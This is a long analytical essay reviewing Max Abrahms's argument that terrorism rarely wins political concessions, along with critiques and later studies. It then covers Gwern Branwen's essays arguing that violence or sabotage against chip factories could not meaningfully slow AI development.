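# Abrahms's thesis that terrorism fails, and what it implies for violence against AI and for AI misuse

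## Abrahms's case: terrorism rarely wins concessions, and its members want something else

The political scientist Max Abrahms argues that attacks on civilians almost never win political concessions, and that people join terrorist groups mainly for the company of other members. He presented the evidence on concessions in *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (2006) and the evidence on motives in *What Terrorists Really Want* (2008), both published in the journal *International Security*. Terrorism here means violence by a non-state group against civilians to force a change of policy. The essayist Gwern Branwen later built on both claims. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now use them to argue that violence cannot slow AI development, and to judge how likely terrorists are to do great harm with an AI system's help.

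### The strategic model

Abrahms argues against what he calls the strategic model, the view that terrorists are rational actors who attack civilians because they expect political gains. In Kydd and Walter's version of the model, set out in *The Strategies of Terrorism* (2006), a terrorist group is too weak to impose its will by force, but it may be able to change what other people believe about its commitment and its capacity to do damage. Threats alone will not do this, because anyone can make one. An attack is hard to carry out, so it makes the threat more credible. Robert Pape linked six of eleven suicide campaigns to significant policy changes by the target state, and concluded that terrorists had learned that suicide attacks work.

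Abrahms breaks the model into three assumptions: terrorists have fairly stable political goals, they weigh the likely political results of at least the most obvious options, and they choose terrorism when they expect it to achieve more politically than the alternatives. If these assumptions hold, terrorist groups should get what they want at least some of the time, and should give up terrorism when it keeps failing.

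Whether terrorism "works" depends on what the word means. Combat effectiveness is how much damage a group inflicts, whatever it gains politically. Strategic effectiveness is how far the group achieves its stated political aims. Abrahms explicitly measures only strategic effectiveness. The attacks of September 11, 2001 killed almost 3,000 people, yet he records three failures and one "limited success" for al-Qaida. He also leaves out campaigns that seek only money or the release of prisoners, and he does not count publicity or new supporters as success. He grants that terrorism often brings both. For example, the United Nations invited Yasser Arafat to speak 18 months after Palestinian terrorists killed eleven Israeli Olympians at the 1972 Munich Games.

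### Forty-two objectives, three successes

Earlier writers had mostly relied on game theory, single cases or a handful of famous victories. To avoid picking the cases himself, Abrahms studied all 28 groups that the US State Department had designated as foreign terrorist organizations since 2001. The department lists any group that deliberately attacks noncombatants, even if most of its targets are soldiers, so the sample covers more than terrorism as this report uses the term. On average the groups had been active since 1978, so they had had time to make progress toward their goals.

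He then used standard reference works to list the groups' stated objectives, 42 in all, ranging from a Basque state to the utopian society that Aum Shinrikyo hoped to establish in Japan. He graded each objective as a total success, partial success, limited success or no success.

The scoring rules favored the groups in several ways:

- A partial success counted as a success, and only an objective with no perceptible progress counted as a failure. A limited success counted as neither.
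- A victory from before 2001 still counted.
- Terrorism got the credit for every success, even where something else, such as a peace process, may have helped.
- A group lost no marks for provoking a response that set its cause back.
- Al-Qaida's affiliates had to answer only for their national struggles, not for al-Qaida's global aims.

Even so, the groups achieved three of the 42 objectives, or 7 percent. Hezbollah drove international peacekeepers out of Lebanon in 1984 and the Israeli army out of the south of the country in 2000, both total successes. The Tamil Tigers won control of parts of northern and eastern Sri Lanka from 1990, a partial success. Adding the four limited successes brings the figure to 17 percent. (The rule that a limited success is neither success nor failure matters little here. Without those four cases the rate is 3 in 38, or 8 percent.)

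Abrahms compares this with economic sanctions, which scholars consider a weak form of pressure and which succeeded 34 percent of the time in one leading study. The comparison is rough, because he did not score the sanctions cases by his own rules and because states that impose sanctions are far stronger than terrorist groups. Abrahms replies that anyone who blames terrorist groups' failure on their weakness already agrees that they fail.

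A group's success depended partly on what it demanded. Abrahms calls an objective limited when it concerns territory, such as ending an occupation or gaining a homeland, and maximalist when the group wants to transform the target's political system or destroy its society. Groups achieved three of their eight limited objectives and none of their maximalist ones. But he thinks a group's choice of targets explains more. Using a RAND database of attacks, he separated guerrilla groups, which mostly attack military and diplomatic targets, from civilian-centric groups, which mostly attack civilian targets. Guerrilla groups achieved all the successes.

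He reports no test of whether chance could have produced that pattern. The tally below and the odds that follow are this reference's own, based on the rows of his table.

| | Objectives | Total or partial success | Limited success | No success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guerrilla groups | 14 | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| Civilian-centric groups | 28 | 0 | 3 | 25 |
| All groups | 42 | 3 | 4 | 35 |

If the choice of target made no difference and the three successes fell at random among the 42 objectives, all three would land among the guerrilla groups' 14 objectives about 3 percent of the time (364 of the 11,480 possible combinations). That looks like good evidence for Abrahms.

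This evidence is weaker than it looks. Two of the three successes belong to Hezbollah, and a group strong enough to win once is more likely to win again. If we count groups instead of objectives, nine of the 28 are guerrilla groups, including both winners. That would happen by chance about 10 percent of the time (36/378). The limited successes also point the other way, since three of the four went to civilian-centric groups (al-Qaida, Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad). If limited successes count, guerrilla groups achieved four of their 14 objectives and civilian-centric groups three of their 28. A gap at least that large in the guerrillas' favor would occur by chance about 15 percent of the time.

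The type of demand may also have affected the results. All three successes were territorial, and guerrilla groups held five of the eight territorial objectives. They achieved three of those five, while the other groups achieved none of their three, a split that chance would produce 18 percent of the time (10/56). Abrahms may be right that target choice matters more than the type of demand, but two winning groups are too few to settle it. The evidence that the overall success rate is low is much stronger.

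### Why attacks on civilians would backfire

Abrahms spends most of the 2006 paper explaining why attacking civilians should fail even when the demand is modest. He bases the explanation on correspondent inference theory, which the social psychologist Edward Jones developed in the 1960s and 1970s. According to the theory, observers tend to infer the aim of an act from its effects. In Jones's example, a boy sees his mother close the door, notices that the room is quieter, and concludes that she wanted quiet.

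Applied to terrorism, the reasoning starts with a group attacking civilians to win, say, independence for a province. People in the target country see deaths, fear, economic damage and lost civil liberties. They assume the group wanted these effects and conclude that it means to destroy their society. As an article on openDemocracy points out, countries rarely know much about terrorists before being attacked, so people have little else to judge by. A concession then looks pointless, because they don't expect a province to satisfy a group they believe wants the whole country ruined.

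Abrahms's most detailed case is Russian opinion on Chechnya. During the first Chechen war, from 1994 to 1996, Chechen guerrillas fought Russian troops inside Chechnya, and most Russians understood that they were fighting for independence. About 70 percent of Russians opposed the war. President Boris Yeltsin, facing an election, called for negotiations, and his approval rating rose from 21 percent to 52 percent in three months. The Khasavyurt agreement of August 1996 gave Chechnya de facto self-rule, and Abrahms reads it as committing Russia to give up the territory by December 2001.

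In September 1999 three bombs in Russian apartment buildings killed 229 civilians, and the government blamed Chechens. Afterwards only 15 percent of Russians thought the Chechens were fighting for independence, while almost twice as many named motives such as killing Russians or bringing the country to its knees. During the first war Russians had preferred an independent Chechnya to continued fighting by two to one, but the ratio reversed after the bombings. Six months later 73 percent favored the advance into Chechnya and 19 percent favored talks. In a 2002 poll, 71 percent still liked the idea of trading land for peace but had come to think the Chechens could not be trusted to keep such a deal, most often because of the terrorist acts.

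This fits the theory well, though other things changed at the same time. Several of the polls date from a year or more after the bombings, when Russia was deep in a second war that a new president, Vladimir Putin, was presenting as a campaign against terrorism. The polls cannot separate the effect of the bombs from the effect of the war and of Putin's account of it. (Investigators never definitively established who planted the bombs, but for the theory it is enough that Russians believed it was Chechens.)

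Abrahms adds two shorter cases. After September 11, only 15 percent of Americans agreed that US foreign policy was partly the reason for al-Qaida's terrorism, although al-Qaida's statements focus almost entirely on that policy. He admits that the United States would never have met al-Qaida's demands in full anyway. The other is the first intifada, the Palestinian uprising that began in 1987. Only 15 percent of Palestinian demonstrations were violent, yet 80 percent of Israelis called the Palestinians' methods mainly violent, and 66 percent thought the uprising was aimed at the existence of Israel. Israelis who saw the methods as mainly violent were more likely to think the goal was to destroy Israel, whatever their party. This finding is closer to a test of his argument than anything in the other two cases, because it compares people who lived through the same events. But it is still a correlation,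 and Israel did agree to trade land for peace in 1993, which Abrahms attributes to American pressure and demographic worries.

Abrahms selected only cases in which the target country inferred that its attackers had maximalist aims and that inference impeded concessions. His three cases can therefore illustrate the mechanism, but not show how often it operates. He calls the evidence preliminary and notes that the inference may fade. Both Russians and Americans grew more open to a smaller role in the regions concerned as the attacks receded.

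### Seven puzzles

If terrorism fails this regularly, why do people keep at it? The 2006 paper left the question for later research, and among its suggested answers was that terrorists overrate their chances. By 2008 Abrahms had a different answer. He first listed seven habits of terrorist groups that a political strategist should not have:

1. They do not achieve their stated goals by attacking civilians, and often set them back. After the Irish Republican Army (IRA) attacked the British public, support in Britain for leaving Northern Ireland fell.
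2. They do not use terrorism as a last resort, and seldom become peaceful parties. Countries with more freedom of speech and assembly have more terrorist groups, and in Italy terrorism appeared at the very start of the protest wave of the 1960s.
3. They reject compromise by reflex. The al-Aqsa Martyrs Brigades, which say they want a state in the West Bank and Gaza, met an Israeli offer of Gaza and most of the West Bank in January 2001 with a wave of attacks.
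4. Their platforms keep changing. France's Action Directe moved from opposing Israel to opposing nuclear energy and then the Catholic Church.
5. They mostly attack anonymously. Nobody identified the perpetrators of 64 percent of attacks worldwide since 1968, and a government cannot make concessions to an unknown party.
6. They fight groups that want the same thing. In the mid-1980s the Tamil Tigers set about destroying other Tamil organizations instead of attacking the Sri Lankan government.
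7. They do not disband, whether they have failed for decades or their grievance has gone. When the Vietnam War ended, West Germany's Red Army Faction took up the Palestinian cause.

Abrahms addresses two replies from defenders of the strategic model. The first is that terrorists may misjudge their chances. But James Fearon's work on civil wars suggests that both sides learn how strong and determined the other is within a few years of fighting, and terrorist groups carry on for decades. The second is that terrorists' aims may be too extreme for any deal. Abrahms answers that many groups have ordinary nationalist aims, and that even an extremist should prefer part of what he wants to nothing. He says less about the possibility that a group turns down a good offer because it does not believe the government will honor it.

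The sixth puzzle can also be explained politically. In the early years of Algeria's war of independence, two rival nationalist movements killed each other's members. Abrahms cites a historian who found that the movements did not disagree about what kind of society Algeria should become, but they could still have been fighting over who would rule it.

Abrahms's point about changing platforms conflicts with his own 2006 paper. There he judged groups by their stated objectives, which he considered a stable and reliable guide to their intentions, and he described al-Qaida's demands as consistent since 1998. In the 2008 paper, he uses al-Qaida as a prime example of unstable goals. If the later paper is right, he had earlier judged many terrorists by goals they were not trying to achieve.

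### The solidarity motive

Psychiatric studies find terrorists strikingly normal, and Abrahms thinks they are rational people who want something other than what their organizations announce. The idea comes from organization theory. Chester Barnard argued in 1938 that people decide whether to stay in an organization by what they personally get from it, and that fellowship often matters more to them than the official purpose. An organization whose members feel this way will try to survive even if that means sacrificing its official aims. Abrahms says the seven habits, which include refusing deals, inventing new causes, avoiding retaliation through anonymity and killing off competitors for recruits, all keep the group going.

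According to Abrahms, most terrorist groups consist largely of unmarried young men, or of widows, who had no job before joining. In Marc Sageman's sample of 172 jihadists, 80 percent were unassimilated immigrants or the children of immigrants, though many of them were married. Recruiters for several groups look for drifting young men rather than committed believers. Members form closer bonds than most clubs or parties offer, partly because of the danger. Attacks tend to raise morale and attract recruits even when they gain nothing politically.

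In interviews with 1,100 Turkish terrorists, respondents were ten times more likely to say they had joined because their friends were members than because of ideology. Case studies of groups from the IRA to Aum Shinrikyo found that friendship came before belief. In one study, nearly half the IRA members did not know about the discrimination against Catholics that the IRA complained of in its statements. When an interviewer asked what society the Red Army Faction hoped to create, its founder replied, "That is not our concern."

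Abrahms also notes that in the 1970s thousands of terrorists from dozens of countries and every political orientation traveled to Palestinian training camps. Later recruits went to Afghanistan, often with little idea of where they would fight afterwards. Members of al-Qaida's network preferred tight clusters of friends. He adds that terrorist groups commonly end when their founders grow old and young people do not want to join, regardless of what has happened to the original grievance.

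The strongest quantitative evidence concerns social ties. Researchers at West Point reviewed US government summaries of the cases against 516 Guantanamo detainees and found that knowing an al-Qaida member predicted a turn to terrorism better than belief in jihad did. But such ties may show how people join rather than why they want to. Someone angry about politics who knows no terrorists has no one to approach about joining, so members will have had friends inside even if politics drove them. The Turkish interviews are more direct evidence of motive, although people do not always know or say why they did something.

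Abrahms concedes that the data are too thin to establish causation firmly and that no single cause could explain every group. His theory is about organizations, so it largely leaves out people who act alone. He applies it to terrorism in general because members of organizations carry out nearly all attacks.

Governments usually try to make terrorism politically useless by refusing concessions, or politically unnecessary by granting some or by promoting democracy. None of this should work well on people who are not mainly after political results, and Abrahms says that all three approaches have poor records. He recommends that police pay more attention to socially isolated people than to politically aggrieved ones, and investigate outward from known terrorists through their friends and relatives. He also recommends turning members against each other, as Italy did in the early 1980s by shortening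 prison sentences for members of the Red Brigades who informed on their comrades. The group soon fell apart, and he calls this the only clear-cut success of any counterterrorism strategy since the late 1960s. To keep people from joining, he recommends action against bigotry, support for moderate mosques and civic associations where lonely young men can find friends, and more care to avoid killing bystanders in military operations.

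This is very different from his position two years earlier, in 2006, when he wrote that convincing terrorists that attacking civilians doesn't work would do much to stop the violence. If most terrorists belong to their groups because of their friends, proof that terrorism fails will change few existing members' minds.

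## The case that terrorism sometimes works, and what later studies found

The best evidence that terrorism can win concessions comes from suicide attacks. In *The Strategic Logic of Suicide Terrorism*, Pape (2003) collected all 188 he could find from 1980 to 2001. His definition of terrorism is wider than the one used here because it includes attacks on soldiers. Nearly all the attacks belonged to organized campaigns with a stated goal. Eleven of these campaigns were over by the end of 2001, and in six of them the target government changed its policy in the direction the group wanted.

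| Campaign | What the target did | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Hezbollah, 1983 | US and French forces left Lebanon | Lebanon was a minor interest for both countries |
| Hezbollah, 1983–85 | Israel left most of southern Lebanon | Israel kept a buffer zone for another 15 years |
| Tamil Tigers, 1990–94 | Sri Lanka opened negotiations | The government refused independence, and the war resumed |
| Hamas, 1994 | Israel withdrew from parts of Gaza | Israel had already agreed to withdraw |
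| Hamas, 1994–95 | Israel agreed to leave some West Bank towns | Israel had already agreed to withdraw |
| Hamas, 1997 | Israel released Hamas's leader, Ahmed Yassin | Israel did so to get back agents captured in Jordan |

Pape points out these complications himself. He calls most of the gains modest and reversible, and counts only the Hezbollah and Tamil Tiger cases as clear results of coercion. He also expects more ambitious campaigns to fail, because governments will bear heavy losses before giving up anything vital.

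His most interesting case is Gaza in April 1994. The Oslo Accords required Israel to finish withdrawing by April 13, but talks had stalled over the size of the Palestinian police force and over who could prosecute certain crimes. Hamas suicide bombers killed 15 Israeli civilians on April 6 and 13. On April 18 the Israeli parliament voted to withdraw, effectively accepting the Palestinian position on both questions, and Hamas dropped three more attacks it had planned. Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin had said after the bombings that Israel's only response was to speed up the negotiations. But he was negotiating with Hamas's rival, the Palestine Liberation Organization, and he presented a deal as an answer to "the enemies of peace." The bombings may have got Israeli troops out sooner, but they also helped advance a compromise Hamas disliked.

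The timing of Hamas's attacks fits poorly with Abrahms's claim that terrorists mainly want each other's company. In 1995 Hamas held back during the spring to give the negotiators a chance, attacked in the summer when it thought Israel was stalling, and stopped once Israel sped up the negotiations. A group that cared little about political results would have had less reason to time its attacks this way.

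### Abrahms's reply to Pape

Middle East Forum's *The Limits of Terrorism* reports Abrahms's objection that scholars who think terrorism works look at a few famous victories and ignore a much larger number of failures. This isn't quite fair to Pape, who also counted failed suicide campaigns. But suicide attacks made up only 3 percent of terrorist attacks in the period he studied and caused 48 percent of the deaths, excluding September 11, so their success rate may not hold for ordinary terrorism.

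Abrahms also thinks several of Pape's successes are exaggerated, according to an essay on E-International Relations. Under the rules of Abrahms's 2006 study, a prisoner release would not count as a success, and talks that led nowhere hardly would. That leaves four successes in eleven campaigns. Two are Hezbollah's, and Abrahms also counts Hezbollah as successful but classes it as a guerrilla group. (The bombing that led the United States to leave Lebanon killed 241 people in a Marine barracks.) The other two are Hamas's, and Abrahms himself credited Hamas with a limited success. Abrahms and Pape therefore disagree more about how to classify the campaigns than about what happened.

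*Terrorism Success Stories Revisited* makes a similar argument about the Irgun (a Jewish group that fought British rule in Palestine), the African National Congress and Hezbollah. All three mostly attacked military and government targets, but the distinction between these and civilian targets is not always clear. The Irgun's best-known attack, on the King David Hotel in 1946, hit the British administration's headquarters and killed 91 people, many of them civilians. If scholars reclassified every successful group as a guerrilla group, the thesis would be true by definition. Abrahms mostly avoids this by counting each group's attacks in a database, but a count cannot show which attacks influenced the government.

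### When pressure should work

Kydd and Walter explain why results might vary so much. A group using what they call a strategy of attrition tries to convince a government that the harm from keeping a policy will outweigh the benefit. This should work best when the government has little at stake, cannot retaliate freely and cannot tolerate many losses. The United States left Lebanon after the barracks bombing, but went to war after September 11. Britain gave up Cyprus, Palestine and Aden when holding them no longer seemed worth the lives lost.

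They describe four other strategies. Intimidation frightens a population into obeying the group. Provocation draws the government into indiscriminate violence that pushes people toward the group. Spoiling wrecks a peace process by making moderates on the group's own side look weak or untrustworthy. Outbidding shows the public that the group is more committed than its rivals.

Abrahms treats a harsher government policy as a sign that terrorism failed, which is a problem if the attackers wanted to provoke one. In a 2015 post, he lists countries that hardened their policies after attacks by Islamic State and other Islamists. For example, the United States expanded its bombing after the beheading of the journalist James Foley, and Jordan did the same after Islamic State burned a Jordanian captive to death. Islamic State may have wanted some of these responses. But a provoked government can also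 destroy the group, and by March 2019 Islamic State had lost all its territory in Iraq and Syria. A harsh response alone is therefore weak evidence of success or failure, and what later happens to the group matters more.

### Madrid, 2004

On March 11, 2004, ten bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed 191 people. Three days later, Spanish voters replaced the conservative Popular Party, which had supported the war in Iraq, with the Socialists, who had promised to bring the troops home. The troops left Iraq within months. Rose and Murphy (2007), in *Does Terrorism Ever Work?*, agree with Abrahms that terrorism rarely works, but they count Madrid as a partial success. It was only partial because the bombers also wanted Spain out of Afghanistan. The bombers were a loose network of jihadists, so a study of officially listed organizations would not include them.

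The Popular Party had led by five points earlier in March but lost the election by five. In a survey, 28 percent of voters said the bombings had influenced their vote. By one estimate, the attack and the atmosphere around it brought out 1.7 million people who had not planned to vote and kept 300,000 at home, while more than a million others switched to the Socialists.

Abrahms replied to Rose and Murphy that the last polls before the attack showed a near tie and that undecided voters in Spain tend to lean left. He also argued that the government did itself the most damage by blaming the Basque group ETA when the evidence pointed to Islamists.

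Even if the second argument is right, the bombings still mattered, because without them the government would have had nothing to mislead people about. But voters who punish a government for dishonesty are not giving in to a threat, and the Socialists already wanted to leave Iraq. So the attack may well have changed Spanish policy without coercing Spain through fear of another attack.

Abrahms conceded more on the theory, accepting that attacks on civilians could in principle win concessions where the public is already convinced that the attackers' aims are limited. Many Spaniards did not conclude that the bombers wanted to destroy their society, because they already believed the jihadists were angry about Iraq. This qualification is significant because people who have lived with a conflict for decades may already know what the other side wants.

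### Larger samples

Jones and Libicki (2008), in *How Terrorist Groups End*, examined 648 groups that existed between 1968 and 2006. Of the 268 that had ended without most of their members continuing terrorism elsewhere, 43 percent had moved into politics, 40 percent had been broken up by police and intelligence agencies, 10 percent had achieved their goals, and 7 percent had been defeated by military force.

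About 27 groups won, or 4 percent of all 648. The 4 percent figure counts groups that were still fighting as failures, while the 10 percent figure excludes them. Both may understate what terrorists gained, because a group that stopped fighting in return for part of what it wanted could be classified as ending through politics rather than victory. Audrey Kurth Cronin, who studied more than 450 groups for *How Terrorism Ends* (2009), also found that fewer than 5 percent achieved their aims.

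Terrorism's low success rate means little unless it is compared with that of other kinds of violence. In *The Political Effectiveness of Terrorism Revisited* (2012), Abrahms compared 125 violent campaigns and found that those against civilian targets were significantly less likely to win concessions than those against military ones. In *Do Terrorists Win?* (2015), Virginia Page Fortna made a similar comparison of 104 rebel groups in civil wars since 1989. She counted a group as terrorist if it ran a systematic campaign of indiscriminate violence against public civilian targets. These groups were less likely than other rebels to achieve their political aims, although their wars lasted longer. They did somewhat better against democracies but still did not win.

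In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), Maria Stephan and Erica Chenoweth compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. They found that 53 percent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, against 26 percent of the violent ones. The violent campaigns were mostly guerrilla and civil wars, though the study is often used as evidence about terrorism. The results suggest that armed movements do much better than terrorist groups, but still worse than peaceful movements.

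Two studies found that terrorism brought concessions, or at least made people more willing to grant them. *Does Terrorism Work?* (Eric Gould and Esteban Klor, 2010) compared parts of Israel that suffered different numbers of attacks between 1988 and 2006. Local attacks made Israelis more willing to give up territory, but beyond a certain point, further attacks made them less willing. *Rewarding Bad Behavior* (Jakana Thomas, 2014) studied African civil wars from 1989 to 2010. Rebels who carried out more terrorist attacks were more likely to enter negotiations and received more concessions.

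Gould and Klor's finding weakens one of Abrahms's favorite arguments, that terrorism moves voters to the right. There is good evidence for that shift. *The Political Consequences of Terrorism* (2012), a study of 18 parliamentary democracies, found that right-wing governments held on to power better than left-wing ones when facing transnational terrorism. Gould and Klor also found that attacks increased the vote for Israel's right-wing parties. But those parties were moving left on territory at the same time, so a vote for the right was not necessarily a vote against concessions. Gould and Klor did not test whether peaceful methods would have achieved more.

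Thomas and Fortna can both be right, because Thomas measured talks and concessions during a war and Fortna measured how the war ended. A government may negotiate with rebels to stop the bombings but never give them what they are fighting for, as happened with the Tamil Tigers in 1994 and 1995.

### Weak groups or a weak tactic?

Perhaps terrorists fail because they are weak and would have failed with any tactic. Jones and Libicki's figures partly support this. Groups with more than 10,000 members won more than a quarter of the time, while groups with fewer than 1,000 rarely won. Groups involved in an insurgency won 25 percent of the time and negotiated a settlement in nearly half of cases. The political scientist Peter Krause has argued that the debate over whether terrorism works disappears once we account for membership.

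Abrahms (2013) replied that terrorism still reduced the chance of concessions in several studies that controlled for membership, age, outside support and the use of suicide attacks. He also pointed to surveys and laboratory experiments in which violence hardened people's attitudes. In an experiment, the researcher decides who reads about an attack, so the weakness of the attackers cannot explain the result. But opinions in a laboratory are only indirect evidence of how a government would decide.

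Fortna's comparison is more useful than the raw success rates because all her groups were strong enough to fight a civil war. Even so, no study can measure everything that makes a group strong, and rebels may turn to terrorism when they see they are losing. Weakness probably explains a good part of terrorism's failure. The evidence that attacking civilians lowers a group's chances of success is fairly good for wars between rebels and governments, but weaker for small groups that use only terrorism.

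### What else a group may gain

All these figures measure political results. *The effectiveness of terrorism* notes that if terrorism is a way of communicating, it very often succeeds. Polo and González, in *The Power to Resist*, see it as a way for rebels in civil wars to mobilize supporters. Fortna's finding about longer wars suggests that terrorism may also help a group survive.

Abrahms doubts the organizational benefits. He argues that if terrorism attracted supporters, terrorist groups would not have so few members compared with groups that avoid it. This comparison also has a selection problem. Small groups may choose terrorism because they are small, and if so, their size is not evidence about whether attacks help them recruit. His doubt is also hard to reconcile with his 2008 claim that attacks attract recruits, unless attacks attract few recruits and drive away many more people.

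The low rate of political success matters most to a government deciding whether to give in, but publicity and recruits may matter more for predicting whether attacks will continue.

### Can motives be read from results?

In *What Makes Terrorists Tick* (2009), Chenoweth, Miller and colleagues welcomed Abrahms's criticism of the strategic model but said he had rejected the model without enough evidence. They argued that his seven puzzles make sense in light of a group's internal politics, particularly the relationship between leaders and the people they depend on. For example, a leader might refuse a good offer because he would lose his followers if he accepted it.

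Abrahms has since looked more at what happens inside groups. In the 2015 post, he describes research with Philip Potter which found that groups with weak leadership are more likely to attack civilians. Low-ranking members may want to make a name for themselves, may choose easier targets because they have fewer resources, and may understand the political risks less well. This differs from his 2008 account, in which members mainly want friends. The research also implies that many leaders think about politics, and that some attacks on civilians happen because leaders have lost control.

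Abrahms still infers motives from results. He wrote in 2013 that because terrorism impedes concessions, the people who use it must often want something else. Yet in Cato Unbound's *Does Terrorism Really Pay Politically?* (2010), he described inferring intentions from consequences as a common error. His own inference is somewhat different because it rests on groups continuing for decades despite failing. But people can persist in a mistake for a long time, especially if they learn from the wrong examples. In a 1996 declaration quoted by Kydd and Walter, Osama bin Laden argued that America lacked resolve because it had left Lebanon and Somalia after losing soldiers. In both cases the attacks were on troops in places where the United States had little at stake, but bin Laden seems to have drawn a lesson from them about attacking America itself.

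Abrahms has also taken this possibility seriously. In 2012 he and Karolina Lula published *Why Terrorists Overestimate the Odds of Victory*. If terrorists overestimate their chances, they can want political change and still choose a method that fails, so the failure rate cannot show that they want friendship instead. That claim has to rest on the interviews and recruitment studies in Abrahms's 2008 paper, which are suggestive but limited.

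### What happened to the listed groups

Several groups in Abrahms's 2006 sample have since stopped fighting, and their fates mostly support him:

- **The Tamil Tigers** held the territory that Abrahms scored as a partial success until the Sri Lankan army destroyed them in May 2009.
- **ETA** announced a permanent end to its armed campaign in 2011 and dissolved in 2018. The Basque Country is still part of Spain.
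- **The FARC**, a Marxist guerrilla army in Colombia, signed a peace agreement in 2016. It obtained ten guaranteed seats in Congress for two terms and promises of rural reform, but not the Marxist state it had fought for.
- **The PKK**, which had fought Turkey since 1984 for a Kurdish state and later for autonomy, announced in May 2025 that it would disband. Its jailed founder, Abdullah Öcalan, had called for this in a statement that rejected both a separate state and autonomy as solutions.

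Without the Tigers, the only successes left in the 2006 study are Hezbollah's two, and the second proved reversible when Israeli troops went back into southern Lebanon in October 2024. The FARC's deal was a failure by the group's original aims, but it included ten seats in Congress and a land program, so it would probably count as a limited success on Abrahms's scale.

The biggest exception came in Syria. On December 8, 2024, Hayat Tahrir al-Sham led a rebel coalition that captured Damascus, and President Bashar al-Assad fled to Russia. The United States listed the group as a terrorist organization until July 2025. It had begun as the Nusra Front, al-Qaida's Syrian branch, whose suicide bombings killed many civilians, and it broke with al-Qaida in 2016. Its leader, Ahmed al-Sharaa, became Syria's president.

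Earlier studies had not found a victory of this kind. None of the groups in Abrahms's sample achieved a maximalist objective, such as overthrowing a government. Jones and Libicki found that no religious group that ended between 1968 and 2006 had won, and they put al-Qaida's chance of overthrowing any government close to zero. Al-Qaida's former branch has since overthrown one, though al-Qaida itself still has not.

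Hayat Tahrir al-Sham won by military force, not by frightening a government into concessions. By 2024 it had governed much of Idlib province for years and had a trained army. It took Damascus in less than two weeks against demoralized troops, while Assad's main allies, Russia, Iran and Hezbollah, were weakened or busy elsewhere. The case is consistent with Abrahms's argument about attacks on civilians, but it contradicts the looser claim that terrorist organizations never win.

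## Whether violence could slow AI

Gwern Branwen's first essay on the subject, *Terrorism Is Not About Terror* (2009), repeats Abrahms's seven puzzles and treats terrorism's failure as beyond dispute. It quotes Abrahms's statement that 28 well-known groups achieved their goals "0% of the time by attacking civilians." The 7 percent success rate comes from the same sample but includes the victories of groups that mostly attacked soldiers and diplomats.

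Abrahms asked why terrorists win so few concessions. Branwen also asks why they do so little damage. Osama bin Laden boasted that the September 11 attacks cost al-Qaida $500,000 and America more than $500 billion. Three quarters of terrorist attacks in Europe cost less than $10,000 to carry out. If attacks are this cheap and some do enormous harm, a group that wanted to do harm should attempt far more of them. Instead, Branwen finds terrorists fussing over small sums. Al-Qaida's Ayman al-Zawahiri scolded subordinates in Yemen for buying a new fax machine when a used one would have done, and members of the Red Brigades spent more time on paperwork than on terrorism or training. RAND researchers who examined the accounts of al-Qaida in Iraq found that it spent most of its money on its members, who gave up at least half their lifetime income by joining.

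Branwen concludes that terrorism is "about socializing," and partly about status, rather than about terror or even politics. The evidence he collects is more mixed. One study of former Colombian guerrillas found that members stayed for social and practical reasons, but also because of shared beliefs. The psychologist Ariel Merari's team interviewed the families of Palestinian suicide bombers and found that the bombers were not friendless or jobless, which fits poorly with Abrahms's picture of drifting, isolated recruits. The waste may also have more ordinary explanations. Researchers whom Branwen cites suspect that middlemen skim money, and a group that supports the families of its dead and imprisoned members may be buying loyalty, as an army does with pensions.

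Still, Branwen's observation about damage is more useful here. Abrahms measured only strategic effectiveness, while Branwen also claims that terrorists have poor combat effectiveness, a point he develops in another essay, *Terrorism Is Not Effective*.

### Why states could do it and terrorists could not

Branwen applied this to computing in *Slowing Moore's Law* (2012), where he asked whether anyone could delay whole brain emulation (running a copy of a human brain on a computer). Emulation would take far more computing power than existed in 2012, so it depended on Moore's law, the long trend toward cheaper and more powerful chips. Fewer than 14 companies made most of the world's chips, in factories that cost billions of dollars each. Branwen argued that governments could therefore slow the trend by regulating the factories, using military force to enforce the rules if necessary. He did not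 argue that they should. Slower economic growth leads to more deaths, and he wrote that he could not make the case that a delay would be worth it.

He then asked whether a small group could do the same, and gave four reasons why not:

1. Protection is cheap. Guarding a chip factory against anything short of an army costs very little compared with building one, and terrorists barely manage attacks on undefended targets. A first success would also push other owners to spend more on protection. New weapons might change the balance, but Branwen suspected that they would make no overall difference or even favor the defenders.
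2. Terrorist groups are dysfunctional. This comes straight from Abrahms's seven puzzles. Branwen expected a group with a cause as abstruse as AI to do even worse. Radical environmentalists had well-documented grievances and a sympathetic culture around them, yet they achieved nothing beyond petty arson and vandalism.
3. Governments suppress such groups, and the industry rebuilds. Al-Qaida did not withstand the campaign against it in the 2000s, and its surviving branches depend on local grievances. At best a group could strike in one country and its neighbors. That would delay progress by years rather than decades.
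4. The cause offers its followers nothing. Communists could promise recruits high positions after the revolution. Here, success would only mean that chips got no faster.

Branwen adds to the point about dysfunction an argument that philosophers have formalized as the unilateralist's curse. When many people share a goal and any one of them can take a drastic step alone, whether it happens depends on the person most convinced that it would help, who has probably made the largest mistake. Auctions have a similar problem, the winner's curse, because the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value. The risk grows quickly with the number of people. If 100 people consider a harmful act and each independently has a 2 percent chance of wrongly deciding that it would do good, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one decides to go ahead.

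The unilateralist's curse assumes that an act is harmful and explains why somebody may do it anyway, so it does not prove that violence fails. But it gives anyone tempted by violence a good reason for doubt. If nearly everyone who shares their fears has considered the same step and rejected it, the person still tempted is more likely to be the one who is wrong.

Branwen was almost as pessimistic about governments. The United States could have attacked the Soviet Union in the late 1940s to stop it from getting nuclear weapons, but chose an arms race instead. The case for attacking chip factories is much weaker, so he predicted "with ~100% confidence" that no country would ever attack one to delay AI. He also doubted that China would join an agreement to slow the industry.

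When Branwen posted the essay on the forum LessWrong, several readers took it for advocacy. An early version said that "we" might "withhold support from hardware development or actively sabotage it." One reader asked whether he was suggesting that people attack chip factories. Another said they would rather share the planet with uploaded minds than with people who bomb factories, and a third apparently left the forum over the essay. Branwen explained that he had spent scores of hours reading about terrorism and thought it too obvious to mention that terrorism doesn't work. He then changed the title, stated in the summary that terrorism would not work, rewrote the introduction and deleted the old text from the forum. In place of "we," the current version has an organization such as the UN Security Council imposing financial, civil or military penalties.

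### Coercion and sabotage

Abrahms argues that terrorism fails because it turns the public against concessions. Sabotage, meaning destruction intended to stop an activity directly, doesn't need concessions, since a ruined factory produces nothing whatever the public thinks of the saboteurs.

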